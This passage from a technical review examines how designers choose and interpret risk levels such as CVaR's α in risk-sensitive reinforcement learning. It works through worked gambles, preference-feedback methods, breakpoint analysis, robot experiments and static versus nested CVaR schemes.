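| A loss may be 1.5 times as likely as stated | gamble | α = 0.67 |
| A loss may be twice as likely as stated | sure 10 | α = 0.5 |

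A designer could easily hold the beliefs in the first and third rows together. The 5 per cent limit describes which losses they will accept, and the factor of 1.5 how far they trust the model. Both concerns are legitimate, but setting α = 1/k addresses only the second, so it suits a designer who would be risk-neutral if the probabilities were certain.

A designer who has both concerns can account for them together. With a failure limit, they can multiply the model's probability of failure by k before comparing it with the limit, so k = 1.5 turns the gamble's 10 per cent into 15. With CVaR, they can take the risk level α₀ they would choose if they trusted the model completely, and divide it by k. For example, the gamble is worth 12.5 with α₀ = 0.8 alone and 11 with k = 1.5 alone, and the agent accepts in both cases. Using both gives α = 0.53 and a value of 8.75, and the agent refuses.

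CVaR applies the same cap to every outcome, although models usually estimate rare events least reliably. Other distortion functions can allow for this. The Wang distortion with λ = 0.5 multiplies the weight of the worst tenth of outcomes by about 2.2 and that of the worst thousandth by about 4.8. A designer could choose λ to match the likely error at one probability, then check whether the factors at other probabilities are plausible. The factors may be implausibly large for extremely rare events, since they grow without limit as events become rarer.

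Some designers try to make agents robust by rewarding them for entropy, a measure of how random their behaviour is. They still need to choose α carefully, because Ashlag and colleagues prove that such a bonus can worsen risk-averse performance by an arbitrary amount.

### Choosing from a curve

A designer can train agents at several risk levels and plot each agent's mean return against its tail return, instead of fixing α in advance. People can often say which of two results they prefer, even if they couldn't choose between α = 0.2 and α = 0.4. How much the results differ depends heavily on the task (see the next section).

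In the two-option example, the curve has only two points. Every agent trained with α below 0.6 averages 10 overall and 10 over its worst quarter of outcomes, while every agent trained with α above 0.6 averages 14 overall and −4 over its worst quarter. The designer must decide whether raising the overall average by 4 is worth lowering the worst-quarter average by 14.

This question is much more concrete than "which α?", but the designer has already made a choice by looking at the worst quarter of outcomes. If the plot showed the worst 80 per cent instead, the gamble would score 12.5 against 10 and look better on both axes, so nobody would pick the sure 10. Because the reporting level can determine which option looks best, a designer should fix that level, along with any minimum acceptable tail return, before seeing the results. Otherwise the designer can easily choose the most profitable agent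 first and then find a tail measure on which it looks safe.

The tail also contains little data. Of 1,000 test episodes, only 25 fall in the worst 2.5 per cent, so the difference between neighbouring risk levels may be noise. The agent that looks best out of ten was probably somewhat lucky, so the designer should test it again on new episodes. Training ten agents also takes more computation than training one, although the designer can discard nine of them before release.

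### Leaving the setting to the operator

A designer can avoid fixing α during training by making it an input to the policy. The designer draws a new α at the start of each training episode, gives it to the network along with the state, and scores the episode at that level. The operator can later choose any value within the trained range. For example, the operator of a delivery robot could choose a more cautious value for glass than for books.

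Rawat instead changes which quantiles an already trained network averages. But a network trained on risk-neutral behaviour predicts returns as if the agent will stay risk-neutral. Suppose an agent can take a sure 10 now or wait, and waiting leads to a choice between a sure 12 and the usual gamble. A risk-neutral agent would wait and then gamble, so the network's predicted returns for waiting are those of the gamble. If the operator sets α = 0.5, the agent values waiting at 8 and takes the 10. An agent trained with α as an input can learn that it would later choose the sure 12 at this setting, so it waits and gets 12.

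The main drawback is the amount of testing. An agent that behaves well at α = 0.2 and α = 0.4 may not do so at 0.3, because the network has to interpolate and its choices can change abruptly between tested levels. Levels near zero are especially difficult because the relevant outcomes are rare in training. A sensible developer would therefore offer only the range they have tested and record each change to the setting. They could also show operators the predicted consequences, such as "average 14, with a 10 per cent chance of losing 40", next to the value of α. An adjustable policy still needs a default, which many operators will probably never change, so the designer has to use one of the other methods to set it.

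### When people's comparisons supply the reward

Often the designer can't write down the reward and learns it from people instead. A person compares two recorded runs of an agent, or two answers from a language model, and labels the better one. In four recent methods that combine such labels with a risk measure, the designer sets the risk level beforehand rather than inferring it from the labels.

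In Chen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Human Feedback*, a person compares each new run of the agent with one fixed reference run. The method assumes that the person prefers run τ₁ to run τ₂ with probability

σ(r(τ₁) − r(τ₂))

where r is the total reward of a run and σ is a known increasing function, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The algorithm keeps the reward functions that fit the labels well and plans with the most optimistic of them. It applies CVaR at every step, with an α that is part of the stated objective.

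Under this assumption, the designer could not learn α from any number of labels. The person compares two runs that have already finished, so their results are no longer uncertain. Suppose the labeller sees finished runs with the three results in the example, and 10 points equal one unit of r. A labeller would prefer 20 to 10 with probability σ(1) = 0.73, and 10 to −40 with probability σ(5) = 0.99. These probabilities are the same for a labeller with α = 1 and one with α = 0.1, although the two would disagree about the gamble. To learn α, the designer would have to ask about options whose results are still uncertain.

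Real labellers may not follow the assumption. Someone who watches a car pass within a few centimetres of a cyclist may mark the run down even though nobody was hurt. The algorithm would record this caution as a lower reward, and a small α would then add more caution on top. A designer who sets α without checking whether the labels already include caution may make the agent more cautious than intended.

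*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) uses the same model of labels but lets the agent improve both runs in each pair. Its algorithm requires α as an input, and its theory also covers other distortion functions with a bounded slope. In one experiment, a simulated cheetah learned to run from 10,000 comparisons based on cumulative reward, so the labels could not have reflected any human attitude to risk.

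Zhao and colleagues also observe that a designer who reduces the average harmfulness of a language model's answers can overlook answers that harm only a minority of users. This suggests another way to choose α. If returns vary because users get different results, CVaR is the average result for the worst-off fraction α of users, and no group at least that large can do worse on average. A designer who wants to protect every group that makes up at least 5 per cent of users could set α = 0.05. But the designer would still have to decide how small a group to protect, and would need to know how answers affect different users.

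The number of labels available may limit how small α can be, even if the labels cannot determine α. The theory measures regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short of the best policy while it learns. Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret that grows with α^(−(H+1)/2), where H is the number of steps in an episode. With five steps, this factor is 8 at α = 0.5 and 1,000 at α = 0.1. The bound covers the worst case, and many tasks will be easier. But for a related problem with known rewards, they also prove that some exponential growth with H is unavoidable in general.

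Bad labels make small values of α more dangerous as well. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an attacker who can reverse up to C labels. It applies CVaR once to the whole episode, again with α as an input. Its regret bound for K episodes has one term that grows with √(K/α) and another, caused by the attack, that grows with C/α. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies the first by about 3.2 and the second by 10. A false label about a bad run does more damage when α is small, because bad runs then carry more weight. To limit this damage, the algorithm gives less weight to the comparisons for which its estimates are most uncertain, and it fixes each weight before the label arrives. In experiments with four kinds of attack, this consistently reduced regret compared with an unweighted version. A designer who expects manipulated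 labels therefore has a reason to avoid a very small α, even if caution about outcomes favours one.

For language models, the risk level may apply to the model's drift rather than to outcomes. Drift is how far the model's probabilities for each next word or word fragment move from those of a reference model. *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a risk measure to this drift. It builds on direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers without first learning a separate reward. Zhang, Li and colleagues set the risk level, μ, in advance and compared four values between 0.95 and 0.99 on film reviews, using the small model GPT-2 Large. Their method matched or beat a risk-neutral version at predicting which answers people preferred, with less drift. A designer could choose μ from the curve of accuracy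 against drift, but that curve doesn't show which μ would make harmful answers acceptably rare. The α in their formulas is the weight on the drift term, not the worst fraction of outcomes.

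## How much do results change with the risk level?

A small change in α can leave a decision unchanged or reverse it, as in the earlier gamble. Results can change because the agent now pursues a different objective, because it has fewer bad episodes to estimate that objective from, or because conditions after training differ from those in training. Experiments that compare several risk levels often don't separate these causes, so it helps to start with a case where only the objective changes.

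### Why the response comes in steps

We can add a third option to the earlier choice between a sure 10 and a gamble on 20 or −40. The new option pays 14 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. For α of at least 0.1, its CVaR is 14 − 1.9/α, while the gamble's is 20 − 6/α. The agent takes the sure 10 when α is below 0.475, the new option when α is between 0.475 and 0.683, and the gamble above that.

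At α = 0.683, the agent values the new option and the gamble equally, at 11.2, so the value of its objective changes without a jump. But the agent's choice switches as α crosses that point, so the mean return jumps from 12.1 to 14 and the average of the worst tenth of returns falls from −5 to −40. A plot of either quantity against α therefore shows flat stretches separated by jumps.

The same thing happens in any problem with finitely many states, actions and steps, because it has finitely many deterministic policies. Each policy has a fixed return distribution, so its value depends only on the risk level, and the agent follows the policy with the highest value at that level. The best policy can change only where the value curves of two policies cross. For CVaR, the area under the quantile function up to α equals α × CVaR_α. With discrete returns this area is piecewise linear in α, so the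 ranking of two policies can change only finitely many times. An agent with continuous actions, such as steering angles, can shift its behaviour gradually instead.

Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, study how the best policy changes with the risk level β under entropic risk. They call the values of β where the best policy changes "breakpoints", and the full list of best policies with their intervals of β the "optimality front". They prove that the front is finite, so a small change in β usually leaves the best policy unchanged. They also show that if the rewards and transition probabilities are drawn at random, each breakpoint almost surely changes the action in only one state at one time step.

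They also derive a range of β within which the best action is guaranteed not to change. Suppose a risk-neutral agent faces a single decision, the average return of its best action is ΔU higher than that of the second-best, and the possible returns span a range ΔR. The same action then stays best for every β between −8ΔU/ΔR² and 8ΔU/ΔR². For the original gamble and the sure 10, ΔU is 4 and ΔR is 60, so the gamble stays best up to at least β = 8 × 4/3,600 = 0.0089. The true breakpoint is at about 0.018, so the guarantee covers nearly half of the interval from 0 to the breakpoint.

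### Finding every policy on the front

The FindBreaks algorithm uses this guarantee to avoid testing every value of β. It starts at β = 0, jumps to the end of the guaranteed interval, computes the new lead and jumps again. The lead shrinks near a breakpoint, which shortens the jumps, so FindBreaks switches to a small minimum step until the best action changes. Marthe and colleagues tested it on a choice between an even chance of 0 or 1 and a 1 per cent chance of 2. Only a strongly risk-seeking agent, with β below about −3.9, prefers the second option. FindBreaks located this breakpoint with 22 evaluations, whereas a plain grid of the same precision needed 800.

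DOLFIN, short for Distributional Optimality Front Iteration, extends the search to problems with many steps by working backwards from the last step. For each state and each interval of β found so far, it computes the return distribution of every action, assuming the best behaviour afterwards. It then uses FindBreaks to split the interval wherever the best action changes, and carries the results back to the previous step. It outputs all the policies that are best for some β, up to the chosen precision, along with their return distributions. The designer can then calculate any measure for each policy, such as CVaR at α = 0.05, and keep the policy that scores best without choosing a β.

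In the main experiment, a shop stocks up to 10 items and places orders over 10 steps. Each item sells for 4 and costs 2 to buy and 1 per step to store. Ordering costs a further 3, and demand averages 5 items per step. About 10⁷⁶ policies stay within the shop's capacity, but DOLFIN found only 20 on the risk-averse side of the front.

| Measure | Risk-neutral policy | Best policy on the front |
|---|---|---|
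| CVaR at α = 0.05 | 31.45 | 32.54 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 34.68 | 35.56 |
| CVaR at α = 0.2 | 38.44 | 39.03 |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 44.74 | 45.03 |
| Chance of at most half the best mean return | 0.57% | 0.33% |
| Chance of at most a quarter of the best mean return | 0.011% | 0.0013% |

The risk level has little effect on CVaR here. Even at α = 0.05, the best policy on the front improves CVaR by only 3.5 per cent over the risk-neutral policy. But changing the policy can cut the chance of a terrible result by a factor of almost nine, which matters to a shop that such a result would bankrupt. DOLFIN computes these figures from a known model, so neither sampling noise nor a change of conditions can explain the differences.

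The front does not always contain the best policy for the designer's measure. Its policies depend on the current stock and the time left, but not on the profit so far. A policy that also tracks profit can reduce the chance of the worst result in the table by a further factor of 20, but it requires much more computation.

Extreme caution can also stop an agent from completing its task. In a second experiment, an agent crosses a grid to a goal beside a cliff and sometimes moves in a random direction (with probability 0.3 in the paper's main text, but 0.1 in its appendix). The policy on the front that best avoids falls reduces their probability from 4.5 to 3.7 per cent. But at β = 10, the agent stays so far from the edge that it does not try to reach the goal.

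The number of breakpoints seems to grow slowly with the number of available actions. Marthe and colleagues generated random one-step problems and searched for breakpoints between β = −15 and 15. They found an average of 1.25 breakpoints with 5 actions and 2.36 with 50. Ten evenly spaced risk levels would therefore often produce only two or three different choices in such a problem.

### Learning agents that switch where they should

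A learning agent has to find the best policy from experience, so it might not switch policies at the right risk level. *Burning RED* (Rojas and Lee, 2024) tested this with a task in which an agent repeatedly chooses between a red pill and a blue pill. The red pill leads to a state with rewards close to −0.7. The blue pill leads to a state with rewards close to −1.0 half the time and −0.2 the other half. The blue state has a better average reward (−0.6 against −0.7) but a worse tail.

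If we ignore the small spread around each value, the breakpoint is at α = 0.8. For α above 0.5, the blue state's CVaR is −0.2 − 0.4/α, which equals the red state's −0.7 at that point. Rojas and Lee trained agents at six risk levels, with 50 runs at each. The agents learned to stay in the red state at α = 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and in the blue state at 0.85 and 0.9, so raising α from 0.75 to 0.85 was enough to reverse the preference. In this task CVaR applies to the long-run reward per time step, not to the return of an episode, but the results change in the same sudden jumps.

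Some tasks have no breakpoint. When Rojas and Lee trained agents to balance an inverted pendulum, a risk-neutral agent and one with α = 0.1 learned the same policy. This was expected, because good balance improves both the average and the worst rewards. If changing α makes no difference, the cause may be the task rather than a fault in the algorithm.

### Fewer bad episodes to learn from

The red and blue pills give an agent plenty of examples of both good and bad rewards, but many tasks do not. To estimate CVaR from n episodes, an agent averages roughly the worst αn of them. The other episodes help locate the edge of the tail but give no information about how bad the results beyond it are.

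| Risk level α | Tail episodes among 1,000 | Episodes needed for 100 in the tail | Episodes needed for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 200 | 136 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000 | 371 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 | 2,105 |

The last column assumes normally distributed returns with a standard deviation of 1 and uses the usual large-sample formula for the error of a CVaR estimate. The requirement grows more slowly than 1/α because the worst results of a normal distribution lie close together. With fatter tails, the numbers would be higher, sometimes much higher.

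A noisy estimate does harm only if it changes the decision, which is most likely near a breakpoint. Suppose an agent estimates the probability of loss in the original gamble from 100 trials. With α = 0.5 it should refuse the gamble, but it will accept if it sees fewer than nine losses, which happens about 32 per cent of the time. With α = 0.25 it makes this mistake only if it sees fewer than five, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. The more cautious agent has a noisier estimate of the gamble's value but makes fewer mistakes, because the gamble is worth −4 to it, far below the alternative's 10.

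Rare losses are more dangerous because a sample may not contain any. If the loss occurs once in 100 trials instead of once in ten, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 trials contain no loss. In that case, an agent with α = 0.01 would value the gamble at 20 when its true value is −40. It takes about 300 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one loss.

Regret bounds depend on α in a similar way. Dividing the √(K/α) term in Ni and Lai's bound by the number of episodes, K, gives an average shortfall proportional to 1/√(αK), where αK is the number of episodes in the tail. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.01 therefore requires 50 times as many episodes for the same guarantee.

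Algorithms deal with the shortage of tail data differently. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) presents SIRSA, which samples 50 possible environments at each update and learns from the worst fraction α of them. It uses 12 at α = 0.25 and would use none at α = 0.01, because it rounds 0.5 down to zero. An older method, EPOpt, keeps the number of training examples constant by drawing 1/α times as many and discarding the best, which at α = 0.25 means three quarters of what it draws.

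### Sweeps on simulated robots

These two methods give very different results at the same risk level. Xie and colleagues compared them on a task in which a robot arm must insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box has a smaller hole, the farther box fits every peg, and the arm has time to try only one. The size of the peg and the exact distance each command will move the arm are unknown. SIRSA uses recent experience to narrow down the possibilities and acts cautiously given the uncertainty that remains. Here α applies to uncertainty about the environment, not to chance within an episode.

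Ten agents were trained at each risk level and tested on 20 new sets of possible environments, with 50 environments drawn from each set. The table gives the average of the worst result in each set, with its standard error.

| Task and method | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg insertion, SIRSA | 81.1 ± 3.3 | 83.4 ± 4.5 | 76.2 ± 4.4 | 73.5 ± 4.7 |
| Peg insertion, EPOpt | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 11.4 ± 7.6 | 43.2 ± 5.4 | 41.3 ± 5.3 |
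| Four-legged robot, SIRSA | 169.1 ± 9.0 | 167.1 ± 9.3 | 149.6 ± 11.5 | 187.8 ± 7.6 |
| Running cheetah, SIRSA | 3,742 ± 209 | 4,126 ± 72 | 3,583 ± 298 | 4,146 ± 112 |

Xie and colleagues conclude that 0.5 is the best setting for SIRSA on peg insertion, but the evidence is weak. Its lead over 0.25 is 2.3, with a standard error of about 5.6, and its lead over the risk-neutral setting is only about one and a half standard errors. EPOpt's collapse at low α is much clearer. The objective cannot be the whole explanation, because a cautious agent can do well on this task, as SIRSA did. One likely reason is that the worst quarter of EPOpt's data contained almost no successful insertions to learn from.

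On the other two tasks in the table, the best worst-case result came from α = 1, which means no risk aversion. The study also included a version of SIRSA that maximises the average return, so it should behave much like SIRSA at α = 1. This version scored 174.0 with the four-legged robot and 3,774 with the cheetah. The scores of these two nearly identical methods therefore differed by about as much as the scores at some neighbouring risk levels, so a designer can conclude little from the variation in these rows.

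A simple test shows whether the results of a sweep reflect the objective or a problem with learning. In the training conditions, an agent that has fully learned to maximise a measure should score at least as well on it as any other agent. If an agent trained at α = 0.5 beats one trained at α = 0.1 on CVaR at 0.1, the second agent has not fully learned its objective. Similarly, if a cautious agent beats a risk-neutral one on average return, the risk-neutral agent has not fully learned to maximise average return.

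*Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (Schubert, Rosenhahn and colleagues, 2021), which proposes letting an agent adjust its own α, also reports results for fixed risk levels. The experiment used two simulated robots, Ant and Hopper, with friction and body mass varying by up to 20 per cent between episodes and five runs per setting. On Ant, α = 0.25 gave a slightly higher average return than risk-neutral training, while α = 0.75 did badly. On Hopper, α = 0.75 was the best of the fixed levels and α = 0.25 the worst. Only the risk-neutral agent was trained to maximise average return, so its lower return than α = 0.25 on Ant must come from the learning process or from chance. Pessimism may have helped by offsetting a common tendency of learning agents to overestimate the value of their actions.

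These robot results are from 2021 and 2022, and newer algorithms may respond differently to α. But the reversal between Ant and Hopper is a good reason to test a risk level again before using it on a different robot.

### When conditions change after training

A cautious agent can also do better on average when the world has changed since training. Suppose an agent learned about the original gamble when the probability of loss was 0.1, but the probability is now 0.2. The gamble's mean has fallen from 14 to 8, so an agent with α = 0.5, which takes the sure 10, earns more on average than a risk-neutral one. If the probability has instead fallen to 0.02, the gamble's mean is 18.8 and the cautious agent earns 8.8 less on average each time. The best α for the new conditions depends on which way they changed, which can't be determined from the training data.

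Schubert and colleagues looked for this effect in a small grid world, where an agent must pass through a gap in a field of lava while wind sometimes turns it off course. They computed action values for a light south wind, which turns the agent 25 per cent of the time, and then applied CVaR at levels between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. They ran each policy for 100 episodes in each kind of wind.

| Wind in the test | Lowest failure rate | Average over all α | Highest failure rate |
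|---|---|---|---|
| Light south, as in training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Strong south (turns the agent 90% of the time) | 4%, at α = 0.5 | 5% | 7% |
| Light north | 22%, at α = 0.1 | 27% | 33% |
| Light east | 34%, at α = 0.9 | 44% | 49% |

Chance alone could explain why the best α appears to change unpredictably with the wind. Schubert and colleagues conclude from these changes that users will struggle to choose α even in such a simple setting. (Their text swaps the best values for north and east wind.) But if ten identical policies each failed 27 per cent of the time, the best and worst would typically differ by about 14 percentage points over 100 independent episodes, and the observed gap for north wind is 11. For east wind, chance would typically produce a gap of about 15 points, which is the gap they observed. The experiment would need many more episodes per policy to show that the best α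 really changes with the wind.

The effect of the wind is far too large to be due to chance. Changing its direction raised the average failure rate from 0 to 27 or 44 per cent, and no risk level brought the rate below 22 per cent. This agent's model contained only a south wind, and CVaR does not protect against outcomes missing from the model. A designer who expects the wind to change direction would probably gain more from training the agent in several winds than from adjusting α.

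## Does a risk level keep its meaning over many steps?

The risk levels compared so far mostly apply to a single decision or to one judgement of a whole episode. An agent that makes a series of decisions also needs a rule for which outcomes the worst tenth is taken from, because α = 0.1 does not specify this. The agent can apply CVaR once to the total return, apply it again at every step, or reassess the worst tenth of the remaining results whenever it reaches a new state. Researchers use all three schemes, and the same α can lead to opposite choices depending on which one the agent uses.

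Static CVaR applies the measure once, to the whole return:

CVaR_α[R₁ + R₂ + … + R_H]

Nested CVaR works backwards from the last step and applies the measure each time:

CVaR_α[R₁ + CVaR_α[R₂ + CVaR_α[R₃ + …]]]

The inner value is random because it depends on which state the agent reaches, so the outer CVaR applies to it too. The value of a state therefore satisfies the recursion V(s) = max CVaR_α[R + V(s′)], where the maximum is over actions and s′ is the next state.

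Under fixed CVaR, a name from Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, the agent in state s takes the action a with the highest

CVaR_α[Z(s, a)]

where Z(s, a) is the return from that point on. Fixed CVaR uses a full distribution, as static CVaR does, but starts again with the original α at every state. All three schemes reduce to the mean at α = 1 and to the worst case as α approaches 0. In between, they can differ a great deal.

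### Two routes at α = 0.1

Suppose a delivery robot can reach its customer by a bridge or by a highway. A crash costs 100 and a safe trip costs nothing. On the bridge, the robot's brakes have a 10 per cent chance of failing. If they fail, its backup brakes also have a 10 per cent chance of failing, and the robot crashes only if both fail. The highway has ten stretches, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a crash that ends the trip.

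| Route | True chance of a crash | Chance as static CVaR weights it | Chance as nested CVaR weights it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Highway | 9.6% | 96% | 65% |

Static CVaR divides the total chance of a crash by α, while nested CVaR divides the chance at each step. On the bridge, once the brakes have failed, a backup failure fills the whole worst tenth of outcomes, so nested CVaR counts it as certain. It then counts the brake failure as certain too. On the highway, the 1 per cent chance of a crash at each step becomes 10 per cent, which gives a total of 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent over ten steps.

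So neither scheme is always more cautious. A static agent takes the bridge, but a nested agent takes the highway, where it is almost ten times as likely to crash.

This is a problem for a common argument in favour of nested CVaR. Du, Wang and Huang (2022), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, recommend nested CVaR for clinical treatment and unmanned helicopters, arguing that it leads to actions with a smaller chance of catastrophe. They compare two treatments at α = 0.05, one with a 0.25 per cent chance of death and the other with a 0.01 per cent chance, and report that static CVaR favours the deadlier one. But their calculation for the safer treatment fills the worst 5 per cent of cases with a cost of 0.5, which only 1.98 per cent of patients incur, while the rest of that tail has no cost. The correct static CVaR cost of the safer treatment is 0.2 instead of 0.501,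 against 0.43 for the deadlier one, so static and nested CVaR both favour the safer treatment.

Du and colleagues are right that nested CVaR differs from static CVaR at level α^H, where H is the number of steps. With α = 0.1 and H = 10, a crash on the highway counts as certain under static CVaR at that level, but as 65 per cent likely under nested CVaR. No simple conversion seems to exist. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011), in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*, derived conditions under which one kind of measure always dominates the other, but showed that testing whether it does is NP-hard in general, so no known method can do it quickly for every large problem.

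The difference follows from the worst-case interpretation of CVaR, in which an adversary may multiply the probability of each complete history (static CVaR) or each single transition (nested CVaR) by up to 1/α. On the bridge, the nested adversary applies the factor of 10 twice and makes a crash a hundred times as likely. On the highway, the nested adversary can raise the danger of each stretch at most tenfold, while the static adversary can raise the danger of a late stretch far more than that, provided that no complete history becomes more than ten times as likely.

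A designer can choose between nested and static CVaR based on which estimate might be wrong. If the robot might be underestimating the danger on every stretch by a factor of 10, nested CVaR at 0.1 gives the right worst case for the highway. If the doubt is about the chance of a crash over the whole trip, static CVaR fits better.

### Why a static agent's α has to move

A static agent can keep to its original objective only if it adjusts α as the episode unfolds. Godbout and Durand set out the rule, which comes from a decomposition of CVaR over the next state:

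CVaR_α[Z] = min Σ P(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}[Z | s′]

The minimum is over the adversary's factors ξ(s′), which lie between 0 and 1/α and average 1. On reaching s′, the agent's new risk level is α × ξ(s′). The factor is above 1 after bad luck, which raises α and makes the agent less cautious, and below 1 after good luck, which lowers α. Across the possible next states, the new levels average to the old one.

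Gagne and Dayan give an example with a start state, A, and α = 0.1. Going left at A gives a certain reward of −4. Going right gives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to state B, where the agent can take a sure 0 or gamble on 1 (probability 0.9) against −2 (probability 0.1). Planning at A to gamble at B gives a CVaR of 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.7, while planning to take the sure 0 gives a CVaR of 0, so the better plan is to go right and gamble if B comes up. All outcomes at B fall in the worst tenth of outcomes from A, so the adversary's factor is 10 and α rises from 0.1 to 1. A static agent is therefore risk-neutral at B and gambles as planned, whereas a fixed agent applies α = 0.1 again, values the gamble at −2 and takes the 0.

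On the highway, the risk level falls instead. If each stretch carries a danger h, surviving one changes α to (α − h)/(1 − h). With a 1 per cent danger, α falls from 0.1 to 0.091 after one safe stretch, 0.082 after two and 0.015 after nine. On the tenth stretch, the agent treats the 1 per cent danger as 68 per cent, while a nested agent still treats it as 10 per cent. In *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice* (2021), Gagne and Dayan work through a similar case with a 5 per cent danger at each step. A static agent's α falls from 0.3 to 0.26 after one safe step and to 0.22 after two.

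Another way to follow a static objective is to track reward instead of α. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, describe a method that sets a target equal to the α-quantile of the return, subtracts each reward as it arrives, and minimises the expected shortfall below what remains. Once an agent has earned so much that its total cannot fall below the target, static CVaR gives it no reason to prefer one action to another, and it may gamble with the surplus. The agent therefore grows more cautious after good luck only while a total below the target is still possible.

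Adding the current α to the agent's state and computing the best action for every combination of the two can overrate a policy. Many papers used this method until Hau and colleagues found counterexamples in 2023, which Godbout and Durand explain. When a policy's action depends on α, the adversary's move changes the action as well as the probabilities. In one counterexample, the true worst half of outcomes consists of the episodes in which the agent reaches a certain state and takes a cautious action there, so the current α in that state should be 1. But the policy takes that action only when α is at most 0.5, so the computation never pairs the action with an α of 1 and overrates the policy.

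Godbout and Durand also show that no policy of this kind can be best for every starting level. In the same task, agents that start at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 can all reach the same state with a current α of 0.5, and each needs a different action there. Godbout and Durand recommend training separate policies for the levels that matter. An adjustable agent, like the one with a cautious setting for glass, could avoid this problem if its network also received the starting α.

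### Two meanings of time consistency

An agent is time-consistent, in Gagne and Dayan's main sense, if it carries out the plan it made earlier. Static agents do this as long as they update α or the target, and nested agents do it without such updates. Fixed agents can fail to do it, as in state B. A well-trained learning agent may predict at A that it will take the 0 at B, but predicting this doesn't restore the better plan.

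*Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) applies a stricter test to the evaluations themselves. Suppose two options have the same immediate cost, and the first is never worse under a risk measure from the next step on. The measure is time-consistent if the first option is then never worse today either. Under some basic assumptions, only measures with the nested form meet this condition. Static CVaR does not meet it. At α = 0.1, the sure 0 is better than the gamble when evaluated at B, but the plan that includes the gamble is better when evaluated at A. Papers can therefore disagree about whether static CVaR is time-consistent simply because they define the term differently.

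The nested form is easier to compute because the agent needs to know only its current state. However, *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) mentions that static measures are often easier to interpret. For example, static CVaR can be described as "the average of the worst tenth of trips", while nested CVaR has no comparably short description.

Entropic risk mostly avoids this conflict. The exponential of a sum is a product, so applying the measure at each step with the same β gives the same value as applying it once to the total. With a discount factor γ, the two values no longer match. An agent that applies the measure once to the discounted total has to use βγᵗ after t steps, so it becomes steadily less risk-averse about the remaining rewards.

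### What distributional algorithms optimise

Many practical systems use the fixed scheme, often implicitly. The quantile networks that Dabney and colleagues introduced store a return distribution for every action. To train a cautious agent, the algorithm finds the action with the highest CVaR in the next state and uses that action's whole distribution to update the current action's distribution. Nested CVaR looks similar but passes back a single number instead of a full distribution.

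Lim and Malik prove that this procedure can miss both the static and the nested optimum. In one instance of their construction, α = 0.1 and a game pays 1 with probability 0.8. An agent that fails can take a consolation prize of 0.01 or try once more at the same odds. The worst tenth of outcomes from a second try are all zeros, so an agent following the procedure takes the 0.01, and its CVaR from the start is also 0.01. An agent that always tries again ends with nothing 4 per cent of the time and has a CVaR of 0.6. In a variant, the agent chooses at the start between a sure 0.01 and both tries, with no consolation prize after the first. The procedure picks the tries, while nested CVaR would pick the 0.01.

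The loss in CVaR can be large. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that twice chooses between losing 5 for certain and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 otherwise. With α = 0.1, the algorithm refuses both gambles and loses 10 in total, a CVaR of −10, while gambling twice has a CVaR of 79. (The paper's table prints 7.9, apparently because the calculation omits the division by α.) The paper's remedy is to learn a separate value for each history instead of each state.

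Lim and Malik's remedy needs less computation. Their algorithm keeps one distribution per state and action but chooses actions using the moving target. They tested it on three successive choices between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a safer one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. The best policy that ignores past rewards switches to the safe option when α drops below about 0.63. The fixed scheme already chooses the safe option at the last choice when α is below about 0.83, because it doesn't account for how much the earlier rewards widen the spread of the total. The moving target gave a better CVaR at every level tested.

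It also did better at deciding when to exercise stock options for ten large US companies, with prices from 2005 to 2015 used for training and prices from 2016 to 2019 for testing. In the Atari game Asterix, agents trained with the fixed scheme at α = 0.25 had a lower CVaR at that level than risk-neutral agents. That result comes from one game and three training runs, and Lim and Malik say that longer training might change it. Their theory covers only tasks where the best static policy can ignore past rewards, and even there they don't prove that learning converges. Still, a sweep over α with the fixed scheme can mislead a designer even with more data, because the agent isn't maximising CVaR of the whole return.

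### What each scheme predicts about people

The schemes also make different predictions about human caution. In one of Gagne and Dayan's simulations, an agent in a small grid can exit on the right for a reward of 3 or quit on the left for a loss of 2. Falling into lava brings a loss of 15. Each move may push the agent down towards the lava, and moves to the right are twice as likely to do so. In another simulation, an agent walks past a lava pit to reach a goal.

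| Situation | Static | Fixed | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, α = 0.18 | Heads for the goal, even after slipping to the edge | Heads for the goal but turns back after a slip | Quits at once |
| Walk past the pit | Passes closer at first, then keeps further away | Less cautious than nested, with no extra caution late on | Climbs as far from the pit as possible |
| One reward after many equal dangers | Discounts more steeply after surviving | Discounts steeply at first, then less | Discounts at a constant rate |

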